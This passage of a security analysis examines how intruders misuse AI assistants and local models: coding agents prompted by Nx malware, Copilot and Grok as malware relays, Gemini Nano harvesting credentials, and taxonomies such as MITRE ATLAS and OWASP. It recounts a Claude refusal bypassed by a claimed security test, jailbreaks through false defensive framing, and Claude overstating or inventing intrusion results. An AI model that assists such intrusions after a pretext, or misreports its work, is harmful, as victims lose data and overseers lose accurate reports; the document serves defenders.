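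Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes two intrusions. In the first, an attacker connected remotely to a Windows computer and used Claude Code, through its VS Code extension, to prepare tools and reach an outside server over a hidden connection. In the second, commands executed through ChatGPT's desktop app on a Mac read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then opened the user's password store.

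Both applications can run commands for legitimate reasons, so the commands alone aren't enough to identify who directed them. In the Windows case, the remote connection and the hidden channel to an outside server are good evidence of an intruder. The Mac case is less clear, because the same two commands could have come from an attacker, an employee who wanted help logging in to a server, or hidden instructions in the document. Help Net Security states that in both cases attackers misused the application after gaining access, and that neither case shows a flaw in the application. For the Mac, that conclusion depends on Elastic's wider investigation, not on the two commands.

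These cases show that the practice has spread beyond Nx, but not how common it is. In the same period, Elastic confirmed 23 cases in which attackers abused remote-management software, which IT staff use to control computers from a distance. Attackers still seem to use older trusted tools more often than coding agents.

### What the agent added for the attacker

In the Nx attack, the agent added very little. The first request already specified the folders and file types, so an ordinary search command could have done the job, and Gemini in fact ran one to do it. A conventional script also could not have refused or run out of credit. Kaspersky adds that the malware had to wait while the agent worked, which could take a long time.

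The agent did have one practical advantage over a conventional script, whose author has to foresee differences between operating systems. When Gemini's first search command failed on McCarty's Mac because it used options that macOS lacks, Gemini wrote a corrected command and tried again. Okta also credits the agents with using their training and knowledge of the machine to work out the best places to look. That may be partly true of the later requests, which left the choice of folders to the agent, but the first request specified most of the places to search.

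Wiz also thinks that using AI might help malware avoid detection, because the method is new and flexible. The search would have come from a program the developer had installed, and the instructions were in plain language instead of recognisable malicious code. But the script containing them still stole tokens and uploaded files in the ordinary way. Nx's users reported a problem about two hours after the first malicious release, so any gain in stealth was brief.

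The intruder in Elastic's Windows case was already connected to the computer, so they could presumably have run commands without Claude Code. Using the agent may have saved effort or made the activity look more like a developer's normal work, and so harder to detect. How much it helped is unknown, and Elastic still discovered the intrusion.

### Whether the 2025 failure rates apply to newer agents

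The Nx figures are a poor guide to what agents can do for an attacker in 2026. They come from one hurried attack, and the attackers apparently hadn't tested their later requests. The task was also narrow, because they asked the agents to list files but not to judge which ones were valuable.

Gambit Security studied a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 during intrusions into six organisations in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026), the operator asked Claude which of one victim's databases mattered most. Claude ranked them and pointed to the live production database and the store of client documents. At the operator's request, it then copied databases on two servers and transferred one copy to the operator's machine.

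The operator used their own agent, so this was not a living-off-the-land attack. But a victim's agent may run on the same model, and it already has the victim's permissions and access to their files. A script like the one in the Nx attack could prompt it to pick out the valuable files from thousands of useless ones.

The newer agent still made mistakes. At an Australian energy utility, Claude tried to change a firewall's settings and the firewall became unreachable, which can alert a victim. Claude also left text in victims' systems that could have given the attack away.

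Claude also refused to continue in one of the June intrusions, after recognising that it was working on an organisation's live system without confirmed authorisation. The operator opened a new session, claimed to have permission for a security test, and got the help. In the Nx attack, a refusal ended the agent's search because nobody was present to rephrase the request, but an intruder using the victim's computer directly, as in Elastic's Windows case, can keep trying. The 2025 refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often such a person would eventually succeed.

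Folder limits depend less on the model's ability or willingness. Even a more capable agent would find nothing if the product confined it to an empty folder, but in McCarty's tests the same limit worked only some of the time.

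## Web assistants as relays and local models as tools

In the cases covered so far, attackers used assistants for their access to data such as a mailbox or a developer's files. Malware can also use a public chatbot to relay messages to and from its operator, or a language model stored on the victim's computer to sort files or write code. Both uses require a foothold on the victim's computer, because the requests have to be sent from there.

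### Living off trusted sites

Malware that stays on a machine needs a way to receive orders and send back results, which security teams call command and control. If the malware contacts a server the attacker runs, defenders who learn the address can block it and search their records for other infected machines. Many attackers avoid this by passing the messages through a well-known service that companies already allow. Researchers call this "living off trusted sites", though Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware, asks whether "services" would be the better word.

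A quarter of the more than 400 malware families in Recorded Future's *Threat Actors Leverage Internet Services to Enhance Data Theft* (2023) used legitimate services such as Google Drive, Telegram or Discord. Most of these families used the service for only part of their operation, such as storing stolen data. About 29% of the families that used legitimate services, or roughly 7% of all the families, used one for the whole exchange of orders and results. The sample dates from 2021 and 2022 and consists mainly of malware that Recorded Future's own systems recognised, so it may well miss the stealthiest programs.

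Using such a service saves attackers the cost of running a server, and the traffic is hard to tell from an employee's. But they have to work within the service's limits, and its security staff can block them.

### RatGPT, the early version

Beckerich, Plein and Coronado (2023), in *RatGPT*, used ChatGPT as the trusted service. Their test malware prompted ChatGPT to open a page on a website the researchers controlled. ChatGPT fetched the page through a plugin and returned its contents, and the malware carried out any commands they contained. To send data back, the malware put it in the web address of another page and prompted ChatGPT to open that page, much as EchoLeak later did. In a staged test, the researchers extracted the contents of a password file this way.

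The method was awkward to use. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature in July 2023, during the research, and some of the plugins the researchers tried as replacements disappeared or stopped connecting. The malware often had to pass a check for human users on ChatGPT's website. GPT-4 also had a limit on messages in a given period, and the malware used six before its operator could issue a first command. The malware also had to carry access tokens for ChatGPT, which OpenAI could presumably have revoked.

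### Copilot and Grok as relays

In February 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point got past most of these obstacles. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) describes their search for assistants that would open a web page of the user's choice without requiring a sign-in. They found two: the public website of Microsoft's Copilot, which is separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot that reads a company's mail, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

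In general terms, the relay works like this:

1. Malware on the victim's computer opens the assistant's website in a hidden window and asks for a summary of a page on the attacker's site. Anything the malware wants to report is part of the page's address.
2. The assistant fetches the page. The attacker's server receives the report with the request and returns a page that contains an order.
3. The assistant includes the order in its answer.
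4. The malware reads the answer and carries out the order.

The victim's computer connects to Copilot or Grok, never directly to the attacker's server. In the demonstration, the attacker's site posed as a fan club for Siamese cats, and the command only opened the Windows calculator. Some safeguards reacted to requests that obviously contained sensitive data, but they did not detect the data once the researchers encrypted it.

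The Hacker News likens this to earlier abuse of trusted services, and stresses that the attacker must already have compromised the machine and installed malware. The main difference is that the attacker needs no account. Someone who controls malware through Google Drive needs a login or an API key, a code that identifies a customer's program to the provider, and the provider can cancel it to cut off every infected machine that depends on it. Copilot and Grok answered visitors who had neither, so there was nothing to cancel. A provider could block the visitor's network address, but that address belongs to the victim, and the next infected machine would have a different one.

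The relay can still be stopped. The attacker has to run a website, and the assistant's provider can see which one because its own service fetches the page. The provider can refuse to open that site for anyone, restrict which pages its assistant will open, or require a login, as Check Point Research recommends. Beckerich and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that plugins should open only approved sites, or at least check how long a site had existed. A company whose staff don't use a particular assistant can block it.

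Check Point reported the technique to Microsoft and xAI. According to Check Point, Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed how Copilot fetches web pages. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in Techzine's *AI platforms open new route for malware campaigns* is more reserved, saying that attackers on a compromised machine will always try to use whatever services are available, including AI, and that companies need several layers of defence. Both replies are reasonable, because the change makes Copilot harder to use as a relay, but the malware could switch to another service. Check Point mentions no reply from xAI.

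Check Point had not seen attackers use the technique in active campaigns when it published the research. The company sells a product for inspecting traffic to AI services.

### SesameOp

Microsoft (2025) had already found a real case in July 2025, though it involved much less AI. The company was responding to an intrusion by attackers who had been inside a network for several months, apparently to spy. One of their programs, which Microsoft named SesameOp, communicated through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for developers building their own assistants.

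The attackers used the interface to leave encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. SesameOp collected the commands, ran them on the victim's machine and posted the encrypted results in the same account. Each entry had a label marking it as a command, an instruction to wait or a result.

Microsoft and OpenAI investigated together and confirmed that the account used in this exchange had made a limited number of API calls and had not used any model. Attackers could presumably have done the same with any online service that stores text, but OpenAI's had the advantage that many companies now expect traffic to it.

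OpenAI disabled SesameOp's API key and account, a countermeasure that would not work against the Copilot relay. But the relay has a weak point that SesameOp lacked, because it needs a website of the attackers' own. SesameOp didn't need one because OpenAI stored the messages.

Microsoft says that SesameOp misuses built-in capabilities and involves no vulnerability or misconfiguration. OpenAI was due to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, but attackers could still use the method with any other service where they can leave messages. Microsoft published a search that defenders can use to list the programs on a company's machines that contact OpenAI's API and spot any they don't expect.

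### Malware that consults a model

Malware can also use AI services to decide what to do. CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that researchers described in September 2026, queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). It counts their answers as votes and takes the action with the most votes.

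There is no sign yet that this malware has worked on anyone. *When command and control moves into model APIs* (Neely, 2026) summarises an analysis by Talos, Cisco's security research group, which had not confirmed any use against real victims. The public sample contained only dummy credentials. Neely adds that such malware depends on the model providers, whose refusals, rate limits and account controls can interrupt it. Check Point Research also regards malware of this type as largely experimental, and notes that ordinary programmed rules could often do the same job.

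Malware could avoid the providers by carrying its own model. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small models on listing the contents of folders and writing a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker back into a machine. The models had between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. When the researchers set out each task as an algorithm and added examples, the largest model produced working code in at least one of five attempts almost every time. The researchers still judge the models too demanding for widespread use in malware.

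An attacker who uses a model already on the victim's computer needs no credentials for it and doesn't have to bring in several gigabytes of data.

### Using whatever model the victim has

Oesch and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, built a script that looks for models the victim has installed and selects the most capable one from a prepared list. The script contains descriptions of the functions it needs but not their code. It asks the model to write each function, checks that the result is valid code, and runs the finished program. In the demonstration, Google's Gemma 3 wrote code that found and deleted files from a dataset in use for training a model, and that ran again whenever the computer restarted.

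A scanner that examined the script would find no malicious functions in it, and the code can differ from one victim to the next. Unlike an earlier program that had ChatGPT write its functions, the script also contacts no outside service. However, the attacker can't choose the model, and some models will refuse. The paper sorts computers into four tiers by how much this helps the defender:

| What is installed | What the attacker has to do |
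|---|---|
| No local model | Use another method, because this one is impossible |
| A model with strong safety training | Find a sophisticated jailbreak, which may still fail for some kinds of code |
| A model with weak safety training | Give a simple false context for the request |
| An "uncensored" model, altered to remove its restrictions | Ask directly |

Oesch and colleagues conclude that companies should treat a model's refusals as a security feature, and installing an uncensored model as a risk comparable to installing administration tools. People install such models for legitimate reasons, including fiction writing.

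The demonstration suggests that the tiers matter less than this implies. Gemma 3 readily wrote the individual functions, because searching for a file or making a program run at startup is ordinary work, and none of the script's requests contained the whole plan. A model with much stronger safety training would probably have written them too. Refusal matters more when a single function is harmful in itself. Gemma 3 refused a request for an exploit until the researchers presented it as defensive research. The request oddly combined Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, with WPA3, a Wi-Fi security standard. The paper does not report whether the resulting code worked, so the test is evidence about Gemma 3's refusal, not its skill at writing exploits.

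The researchers recommend logging and filtering the requests that reach a local model, but a filter that checks one harmless-looking request at a time has no more information than the model did. They also suggest letting users switch off code generation if they don't need it, which is simpler and would have stopped this script.

The paper describes the work as a preliminary proof of concept and reports no success rate. The attack also works only where somebody has installed a suitable model, which few office workers are likely to have done deliberately.

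### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Many people have a local model without having chosen one. Google's Chrome browser includes Gemini Nano, a model that runs on the user's own computer without contacting Google. Chrome downloads the model when a website first uses it, for instance to summarise text, provided the computer can run it. The model takes up 2 to 4 gigabytes. Microsoft is adding a similar model to its Edge browser.

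In *Living off the Local Model*, published in November 2026, William Fleshman of the US Army Cyber Institute and Joseph Lucas of the chipmaker Nvidia tested what an intruder could do with Gemini Nano. The model cannot open files by itself, so they wrote a script that offered it tools and carried out its tool calls, using scripting languages that computers commonly have already. Once Chrome had downloaded the model, using it caused no network traffic.

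#### Finding credentials

In the main test, Fleshman and Lucas gave the model 500 files. Half contained a credential, such as a password or access key, and the other half contained decoys, such as placeholder passwords.

The model found about 233 of the 250 real credential files, a recall of 0.93. It flagged around 358 files in total, but about 125 of them held no credential, so its precision was 0.65. An intruder would miss few credential files but would have to check many useless ones. When ordinary library code replaced the decoys, recall stayed the same and precision rose to 0.90.

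Precision would be much lower on a real computer, where far fewer than half the files contain credentials. If half the files in the second test also contained credentials, the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the ordinary files. At that rate, if ten of 1,000 files held credentials, it would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 100 others, a precision of under 10%. An intruder would still have only about 110 files to read instead of 1,000. The paper gives no result for a conventional credential scanner on the same files, so it is unclear whether the model does better.

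Speed is another limit. Each request took about 1.4 seconds on a laptop using its graphics processor and 3.7 seconds without it. In McCarty's tests of the Nx requests, Claude once listed 181,071 files. At one request per file, Gemini Nano would need almost three days to read them all at the faster speed, so the intruder would have to narrow the search first.

The model also sorted photographs into ten categories with 98% accuracy, though the dataset's creators had chosen categories that are easy to tell apart. On a set of real emails, it achieved an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting whether a message held any personal data, but only 0.74 for the sensitive kinds, such as financial details. Another AI model had labelled the emails, so these scores measure how far the two models agree.

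#### Carrying out an operation

To act as an agent, a model has to produce correct tool calls. On 840 questions from a standard test, Gemini Nano was right 86% of the time. It scored 90% when it was given one tool and 92% when it had to choose among several. It did worst when none of the tools suited the request, and in a quarter of those cases it made up a plausible call instead of declining.

Fleshman and Lucas then combined these skills in a simulated operation. The model had to read a password from a picture of a sticky note on a desk, use it to unlock an encrypted archive, look through the five files inside, and copy the one containing a private key for logging in to other machines.

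When told only to recover any credentials, the model completed the operation in 60% of trials. It carried out single steps reliably but planned badly, and sometimes wasted its limited steps after finding the key. With a written plan and a checklist of finished steps, it succeeded in 41 of 50 trials (82%). The 60% figure may rest on only 20 trials, in which case part of the gap could be luck. Still, a benefit from detailed instructions fits what Hortea and colleagues found with even smaller models.

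The plan also included much of what an intruder would otherwise have to work out, namely that the password was on a sticky note, that it opened the archive, and that one of the files inside held a credential. An intruder who knew all that would need little help from a model. Private keys normally start with a standard line of text, so a simple search could have picked out the right file. A model was most useful for reading the note, but in seven of the nine failed trials it misread the password and ran out of steps after correcting the mistake. In the other two, it found the key but copied a to-do list instead.

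Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model plans unreliably but reliably carries out a plan that an operator supplies. "Reliably" seems too strong for a system that failed almost one time in five on a short, staged task. They expect the error rate to fall, because Google has good reason to improve how the model reads and acts on web content, and the same improvements help intruders.

Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus software, flagged a version of the script that could take screenshots and move the mouse, because that version resembled a known attack kit. Defender did not flag the smaller version written for the simulated operation.

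### Google's answer and the policies that worked

Fleshman reported the access problem to Google in November 2026, and Google marked the report "Won't Fix". Chrome's security rules don't cover attackers who can already run programs as the user, on the grounds that such code "can do anything you can do". This reasoning is sound for access, since an intruder in this position can read the user's files without Gemini Nano, and no check inside Chrome would change that. Fleshman and Lucas object that leaving such problems unfixed makes Chrome a more dependable tool for attackers and leaves each organisation to decide whether to keep the model.

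They tested four policies that a company can set for Chrome on its computers:

| Chrome policy | Did it prevent use of the model? | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled, switched off | Yes | Web applications that rely on Chrome's built-in AI |
| GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings, set to block the model | Yes, and it deleted any copy already there | Chrome's on-device AI features |
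| RemoteDebuggingAllowed, switched off | Only by one of two routes | Software that automates Chrome through its debugging interface |
| DeveloperToolsAvailability, switched off | Only by one of two routes | The tools that web developers use to inspect pages |

Chrome applies none of these restrictions by default. The two debugging policies could give a company false confidence, because an intruder doesn't need the debugging interface. Fleshman and Lucas advise people who don't need the model to disable it, and everyone else to treat it as they treat PowerShell.

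For organisations that keep the model, they suggest three signs of misuse in a computer's own records. One is a script starting Chrome, often without a visible window and with a separate user profile. Another is a local connection between that script and Chrome soon afterwards, and the third is a copy of the model in a profile that never downloaded it. They have not tested these signs against records from a working company, where developers' testing software also starts Chrome from scripts and could cause false alarms. They would also like browser makers to show users when the model is running, as browsers do for the camera, and to report its use to employers.

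### Whether these are attacks on an assistant

SesameOp was a case of living off trusted sites, not an attack on an assistant. The attackers stored messages in an account that was apparently their own, no model read those messages, and the victim did not need to have used an OpenAI product.

The Copilot relay comes closer, because it depends on the assistant's ability to open web pages, and Microsoft responded by changing that ability. But the assistant is following the requests of its user, the malware, so nobody has taken control of it. The order on the attacker's page is addressed to the malware, so it isn't an indirect prompt injection either. The assistant has only the victim's data that the malware sends it. Carrying stolen data out is arguably a harm in itself, which would bring the relay within the broad sense of living off the land, but the relay would do nothing without the malware,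 which collects the data and executes the orders.

The local models fit the older meaning of living off the land well because, like PowerShell, they are legitimate software that an intruder finds on the machine. But a model needs tools to act as an assistant, and Gemini Nano could not open a file until the intruder's script supplied them. Restricting an assistant's permissions helps when an intruder misuses Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it would achieve nothing here because the model gets its access from the user's account and the script.

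*Living off the Local Model* describes a flaw in another part of Chrome that let a browser extension with only basic permissions take over the panel for Gemini Live, an assistant built into the browser, and through it reach the camera, the microphone and local files. This was an attack on an assistant, and a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because the extension gained access that it did not have. The flaw received a CVE number as a vulnerability. By contrast, an intruder who runs Gemini Nano from the victim's account gets help with the work but no access beyond what the account already has.

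## How security frameworks and researchers classify these attacks

Security teams use public catalogues of attack methods to compare incidents and to check which attacks their defences cover. Two of the best-known catalogues cover AI agents, but neither has a dedicated entry for living off an assistant. MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) sorts them by what goes wrong in the agent.

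ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, has no single entry for ordinary living off the land either, but covers it under several techniques. *Living off the Local Model* gives two examples: running commands through an interpreter such as PowerShell, and having a trusted system program run something on the attacker's behalf. ATT&CK groups techniques by the attacker's goal, while "living off the land" describes where the tools come from, so it falls under more than one group.

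ATT&CK has also expanded its coverage of AI. In October 2026, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced new techniques that are "AI-focused and AI-enabled". These terms suggest a distinction between attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with their help. Some newer names for living off an assistant do not reflect that distinction.

### Where the parts lie in MITRE ATLAS

The closest match in MITRE's ATLAS is T0053, *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which covers anyone who uses access to an agent to call its tools. It applies however they got that access, so it includes both an intruder with a stolen account and an outsider who sends an email. T0053 is wider than even the broad sense of living off the land because it also includes running arbitrary commands through an agent connected to a command line, and those commands can fetch and start a foreign program.

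Other entries cover what the attacker does with the tools. Arranged roughly in the order of an attack, they are:

1. The attacker finds out which tools the agent has (T0084.001). According to MITRE's *Tool Definitions*, this shows what data the agent can reach and whether it offers a way to send data out, such as email.
2. The attacker collects information (T0085). MITRE's *Data from AI Services* concerns the victim organisation's own AI services, such as a chat agent connected to internal documents. The attacker only has to ask, and the service fetches the data.
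3. The attacker looks for passwords and keys (T0098). MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* lists places where an agent may find them, including SharePoint, code repositories, Slack and note-taking apps.
4. The attacker gets the data out (T0086). MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* involves a tool that can write something, for instance by sending an email or updating a customer record. The attacker has the agent put the stolen data into the tool's input, and it ends up in an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls.
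5. The attacker destroys data (T0101). MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers the use of tools that can change or delete things to put systems and services out of action.

Some attacks match these entries well. Barradell-Johns's red team used the techniques in T0085 and T0098 when it asked SharePoint's assistant for passwords. The Atlassian ticket attack is a clear case of T0086, because the assistant wrote the stolen data into the ticket. EchoLeak had the same result but fits T0086 less well, because Copilot did not use a writing tool.

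Under both T0053 and T0085, an agent may have tools or data that its users can't reach directly. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, and it is probably why ATLAS, whose data the site PromptRiskDB republishes, lists T0053 under two attacker goals, execution and privilege escalation. Not every case involves privilege escalation. An intruder who questions Microsoft 365 Copilot from a stolen account normally gets only what that account could already open.

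### One entry for two kinds of tool

T0086 covers both attacks that use prompt injection to make an agent call a legitimate tool and attacks in which the tool itself is malicious. The first kind is living off the land in the broad sense, while the second relies on something the attacker introduced or tampered with. A defender would want to separate the two, because a count of T0086 incidents doesn't show whether a company needs to vet its tools more carefully or restrict the ones it trusts.

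MITRE also describes a mixture of the two, in which a poisoned tool changes what the victim sends through a legitimate tool, or where it goes. The victim uses the legitimate tool normally and has no reason to suspect it. A separate entry, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, covers the tampering itself, including tampering with tools built into the agent. An analyst can record both entries to show that a malicious tool was involved, since T0086 alone does not indicate whether one was.

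The entry seems to have expanded to include malicious tools since Zenity announced it. The company originally described only attackers who use prompts to call an agent's tools.

### Zenity's part in ATLAS

Zenity supplied much of this vocabulary. According to Zenity Labs, its first contribution was eight techniques, four sub-techniques and a case study, drawn from its own catalogue of attacks on generative AI. A second contribution added 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents, including T0085, T0086 and T0084.001. The first ATLAS update of 2026, which Zenity also helped write, added T0098 and T0101.

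Of the six entries above, only T0053 is older than this work on agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists its former name as "LLM Plugin Compromise". The new name better describes living-off-the-land attacks, because "compromise" suggests that the attacker has broken the plugin, when often the plugin is working correctly but on the attacker's instructions.

Zenity has a commercial interest in companies seeing these attacks as a recognised category, but that isn't a reason to doubt the entries, since researchers at other companies have demonstrated most of the attacks described. An ATLAS entry is evidence that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how often the attack happens.

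T0096, one of Zenity's 2026 contributions, covers the misuse of AI service interfaces. It comes closest to using the phrase itself, as Zenity describes it as a way for attackers to "live off the land". SesameOp inspired the entry, although nobody in that case misused a victim's assistant.

ATLAS also includes the Atlassian attack as a case study, under a title beginning "Living Off AI". PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI* reproduces the case, which has eight steps and uses eight techniques. This is a fair example of how finely ATLAS divides attacks. That detail is useful to an analyst who has the full record of an attack, but less so to one who knows only that an assistant gave away some files.

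D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, reproduces the six entries. It is meant to link each attack technique to the digital objects it affects, but MITRE has not yet defined any links for these six.

### OWASP's list

More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to OWASP's list. Its reviewers included representatives of the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Of the ten risks that TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises, four are the most relevant here:

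| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | An attack that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | The Atlassian ticket attack |
| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it inherited | Microsoft's Channel Agent showing a whole channel what only one member may open |
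| Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without isolation or review | Friendly Fire |

Goal hijack and tool misuse are often two stages of one attack. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines goal hijack as manipulating an agent's natural-language input to alter its goals. An outsider can gain control of an agent this way, then misuse its tools. The Atlassian attack needed both stages, so it could reasonably be classified as either.

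Tool misuse is the entry on OWASP's list closest to living off the land. Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* notes that it arises even when an agent stays within its permissions, without malware or privilege escalation. This separates it from ASI03, where the problem is the agent's inherited access. The distinction is less clear in practice. TechRepublic lists excessive privilege as one cause of tool misuse, and an assistant can do harm while staying within its permissions because those permissions are too wide.

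Tech Jack Solutions, a site that explains OWASP's terms, draws a related distinction between tool misuse, which is an event, and "excessive agency", which is a condition. An agent has excessive agency if its owner gave it more capability, permission or autonomy than it needed, so a company can look for the problem before anyone abuses the agent.

The border between ASI02 and ASI05 disappears when the legitimate tool is a command line, so Friendly Fire could also go under ASI02.

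ASI02 also covers events that involve no attacker. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* gives the example of an AI ordering system that a company shut down after an accident. The agent had followed its instructions, using tools it was allowed to use. OWASP calls this pattern, in which an agent repeats tool calls without limit, "loop amplification". A company's count of ASI02 incidents would therefore include such accidents as well as attacks.

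The larger gap concerns attacks in the strict sense. Suppose an intruder signs in to an employee's account and asks the assistant for the papers on a planned takeover. The agent's goal is still to answer its user, and no malicious content has changed it. The request is clear, the agent's input is not poisoned, and the agent has not leaked any credentials, since the intruder already had them. The only cause on the list that might apply is excessive privilege, and only if the employee should not have had access to the papers.

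An earlier OWASP definition, which Tech Jack Solutions quotes, has the same problem. It describes attackers who manipulate agents through "deceptive prompts or commands". That would cover the Nx request disguised as a security test, but hardly a plain question typed into a stolen session.

OWASP intends the list for builders, defenders and decision-makers, and starting from the ways an agent can fail makes sense for builders especially. In a strict living-off-the-land attack, however, the failure is in the identity check at sign-in rather than in the agent. A company could therefore work through the OWASP entries, fix every fault in its assistant, and still have no plan for an intruder who signs in and uses it.

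### LOLAI, a catalogue of products

LOLAI (Living Off The Land AI) lists products instead of techniques. According to LOLAI, each entry describes an agent's capabilities, the systems it runs on and the privileges it requires. It also covers ways to abuse the agent, the matching ATT&CK techniques, the traces that abuse leaves, and how to detect and prevent it.

In March 2026 the LOLAI catalogue had ten agents and referred to 18 ATT&CK techniques. The agents named on its *Living Off The Land AI* page include the code editor Cursor, GitHub Copilot Chat, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft Copilot Chat and n8n, a tool for automating work across more than 400 services. A product's absence from LOLAI doesn't mean it is safe. The Nx malware looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and none of them was among the ten, although that attack had taken place months earlier.

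LOLAI cites LOLBAS as one of its models, but their criteria for inclusion differ. LOLBAS lists files that can do something unexpected, whereas LOLAI lists agents with features such as file access, the ability to run code, or the freedom to act without constant oversight. These features can be part of an agent's expected use, as with Codex, which users install to run commands.

LOLAI has more in common with LOLRMM, another of the catalogues it is modelled on, which lists remote-management tools used in attacks. Like AI assistants, those tools are dangerous because of what they are designed to do. A defender can often treat an odd use of certutil as suspicious in itself, but a coding agent reads files and runs commands in normal use, so LOLAI's entries have to describe how abuse differs from that.

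LOLAI's scope is also broader than living off the land. It covers agents that attackers can weaponize, abuse, or exploit, and its references include known vulnerabilities. It doesn't sort abuse by whether the attacker already has a foothold. For a defender, it works best as an inventory of products to look for on the company's machines.

### Three names and where they came from

Bargury's 2024 talk on Copilot came before the three names now in use. Waizel and colleagues introduced "living off AI" on 19 June 2025 as their own term for the Atlassian attack. That seems to be the earliest dated use, though an earlier one may exist. They treat injection as the core of the idea and consider any environment at risk if its AI acts on untrusted input without isolating it.

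Others soon broadened the term. PointGuard AI, a security company, cites the same attack but defines living off AI as using built-in AI capabilities "without introducing new, easily detectable code". That definition doesn't require injection, so it would also cover an intruder using a stolen account. SecurityWeek uses the term even more broadly, to include criminals who use public web-design services.

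The term "living off the LLM" has the clearest origin. Oesch and colleagues used it as the title of their October 2025 paper about models already installed on a victim's computer, and *Living off the Local Model* credits them with introducing it. Their attack uses a jailbreak, but it isn't indirect prompt injection because their script prompts the model directly.

The history of the term "living off the agent" is less clear, and people who use it disagree about its meaning. *Living-Off-the-Agent* uses it in the strict sense. Rebholz, who wrote the piece, is a former incident responder who writes for Evoke Security, which sells protection for agents. In his example, a finance team asks its agent for financial data every day. An attacker who has stolen a team member's credentials then asks the same agent for the same kind of data, and the company has no obvious way to tell the attacker's request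 from the team's.

Kew's May 2026 blog post, *Your AI agent is the new attack vector*, gives nearly the opposite account. Kew writes that ordinary living off the land starts from a foothold, whereas in the new attack, attackers reach the agent by sending it something. Kew credits the attack's name to unspecified "researchers", so somebody had presumably used it before. Rebholz's article is also from 2026, but it is unclear which came first.

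Two security companies use the phrase in other ways. Aviatrix's *Living off the Agent* uses it as a title for OWASP's tool misuse entry, which covers accidents as well as attacks. Elastic uses "living-off-the-agent activity" to describe security alerts that show an approved coding agent starting commands that open external connections. Analysts can apply Elastic's term before anyone knows who gave the agent its instructions.

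| Name | Who uses it | Whose assistant or model | Is injection included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living off AI | Waizel and colleagues | The victim's | Yes, it is the main method |
| Living off AI | PointGuard AI | The victim's | Yes, but the definition doesn't require it |
| Living off the AI | SecurityWeek | The victim's, and public services that criminals use themselves | Yes |
| Living off the agent | Rebholz | The victim's | No, the attacker has stolen credentials |
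| Living off the agent | Kew | The victim's | Yes |
| Living off the LLM | Oesch and colleagues | A model on the victim's computer | No, the attacker's script prompts the model |

The names don't reliably show which attack an author means. Rebholz and Kew use the same term, but Rebholz's attack is closer to Bargury's post-compromise demonstrations than to what Kew describes. Willison wrote about the Atlassian attack on the day Waizel and colleagues published it, and began with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". The attack was indeed indirect prompt injection under a new name. The name is still useful in its strict sense, where "prompt injection" would be the wrong term.

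### Attackers who bring their own assistant

The broadest definitions also include attackers who use their own AI. A May 2026 Cloud Security Alliance paper, written with AI assistance, cites Kew's post for "living off the agent" and counts a 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude Code as an example. Anthropic's findings from its investigation of that campaign don't support the classification.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. It built its own framework around Claude Code and used MCP to connect Claude to scanners, password crackers and other tools. Some of the commands ran on machines dedicated to penetration testing.

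Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. To get Claude to cooperate, they posed as employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests and split the operation into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

The attackers Anthropic described brought their own tools, including Claude, and its description doesn't mention any assistant belonging to a victim. Anthropic stopped the group by banning its accounts, which fits an attacker who signs up for a service and misuses it. The attackers chose and connected the other tools, which were mostly open-source security software that anyone can download.

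Parts of the campaign resemble ordinary living off the land. Once inside a network, Claude used the victims' own systems against them, logging in to databases with stolen credentials and downloading their contents. That would justify saying that an AI agent lived off the land, but not that the attackers lived off an agent, which is what the paper's term means. The same is true of the ransomware operator that Gambit Security studied in 2026.

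Who can act against an attack depends on whether the assistant belongs to the attacker or the victim. If it belongs to the attacker, its provider can see the requests and close the account, but the victim has no settings to change or conversation to read. In the Nx attack, the assistants belonged to the victims. These developers could have restricted their agents, but banning their accounts would have locked them out.

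Bringing their own assistant also has drawbacks for attackers. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. A victim's assistant may make similar mistakes, but it is already connected to the victim's data, which an outside agent has to break in to reach.

### Distinctions worth keeping

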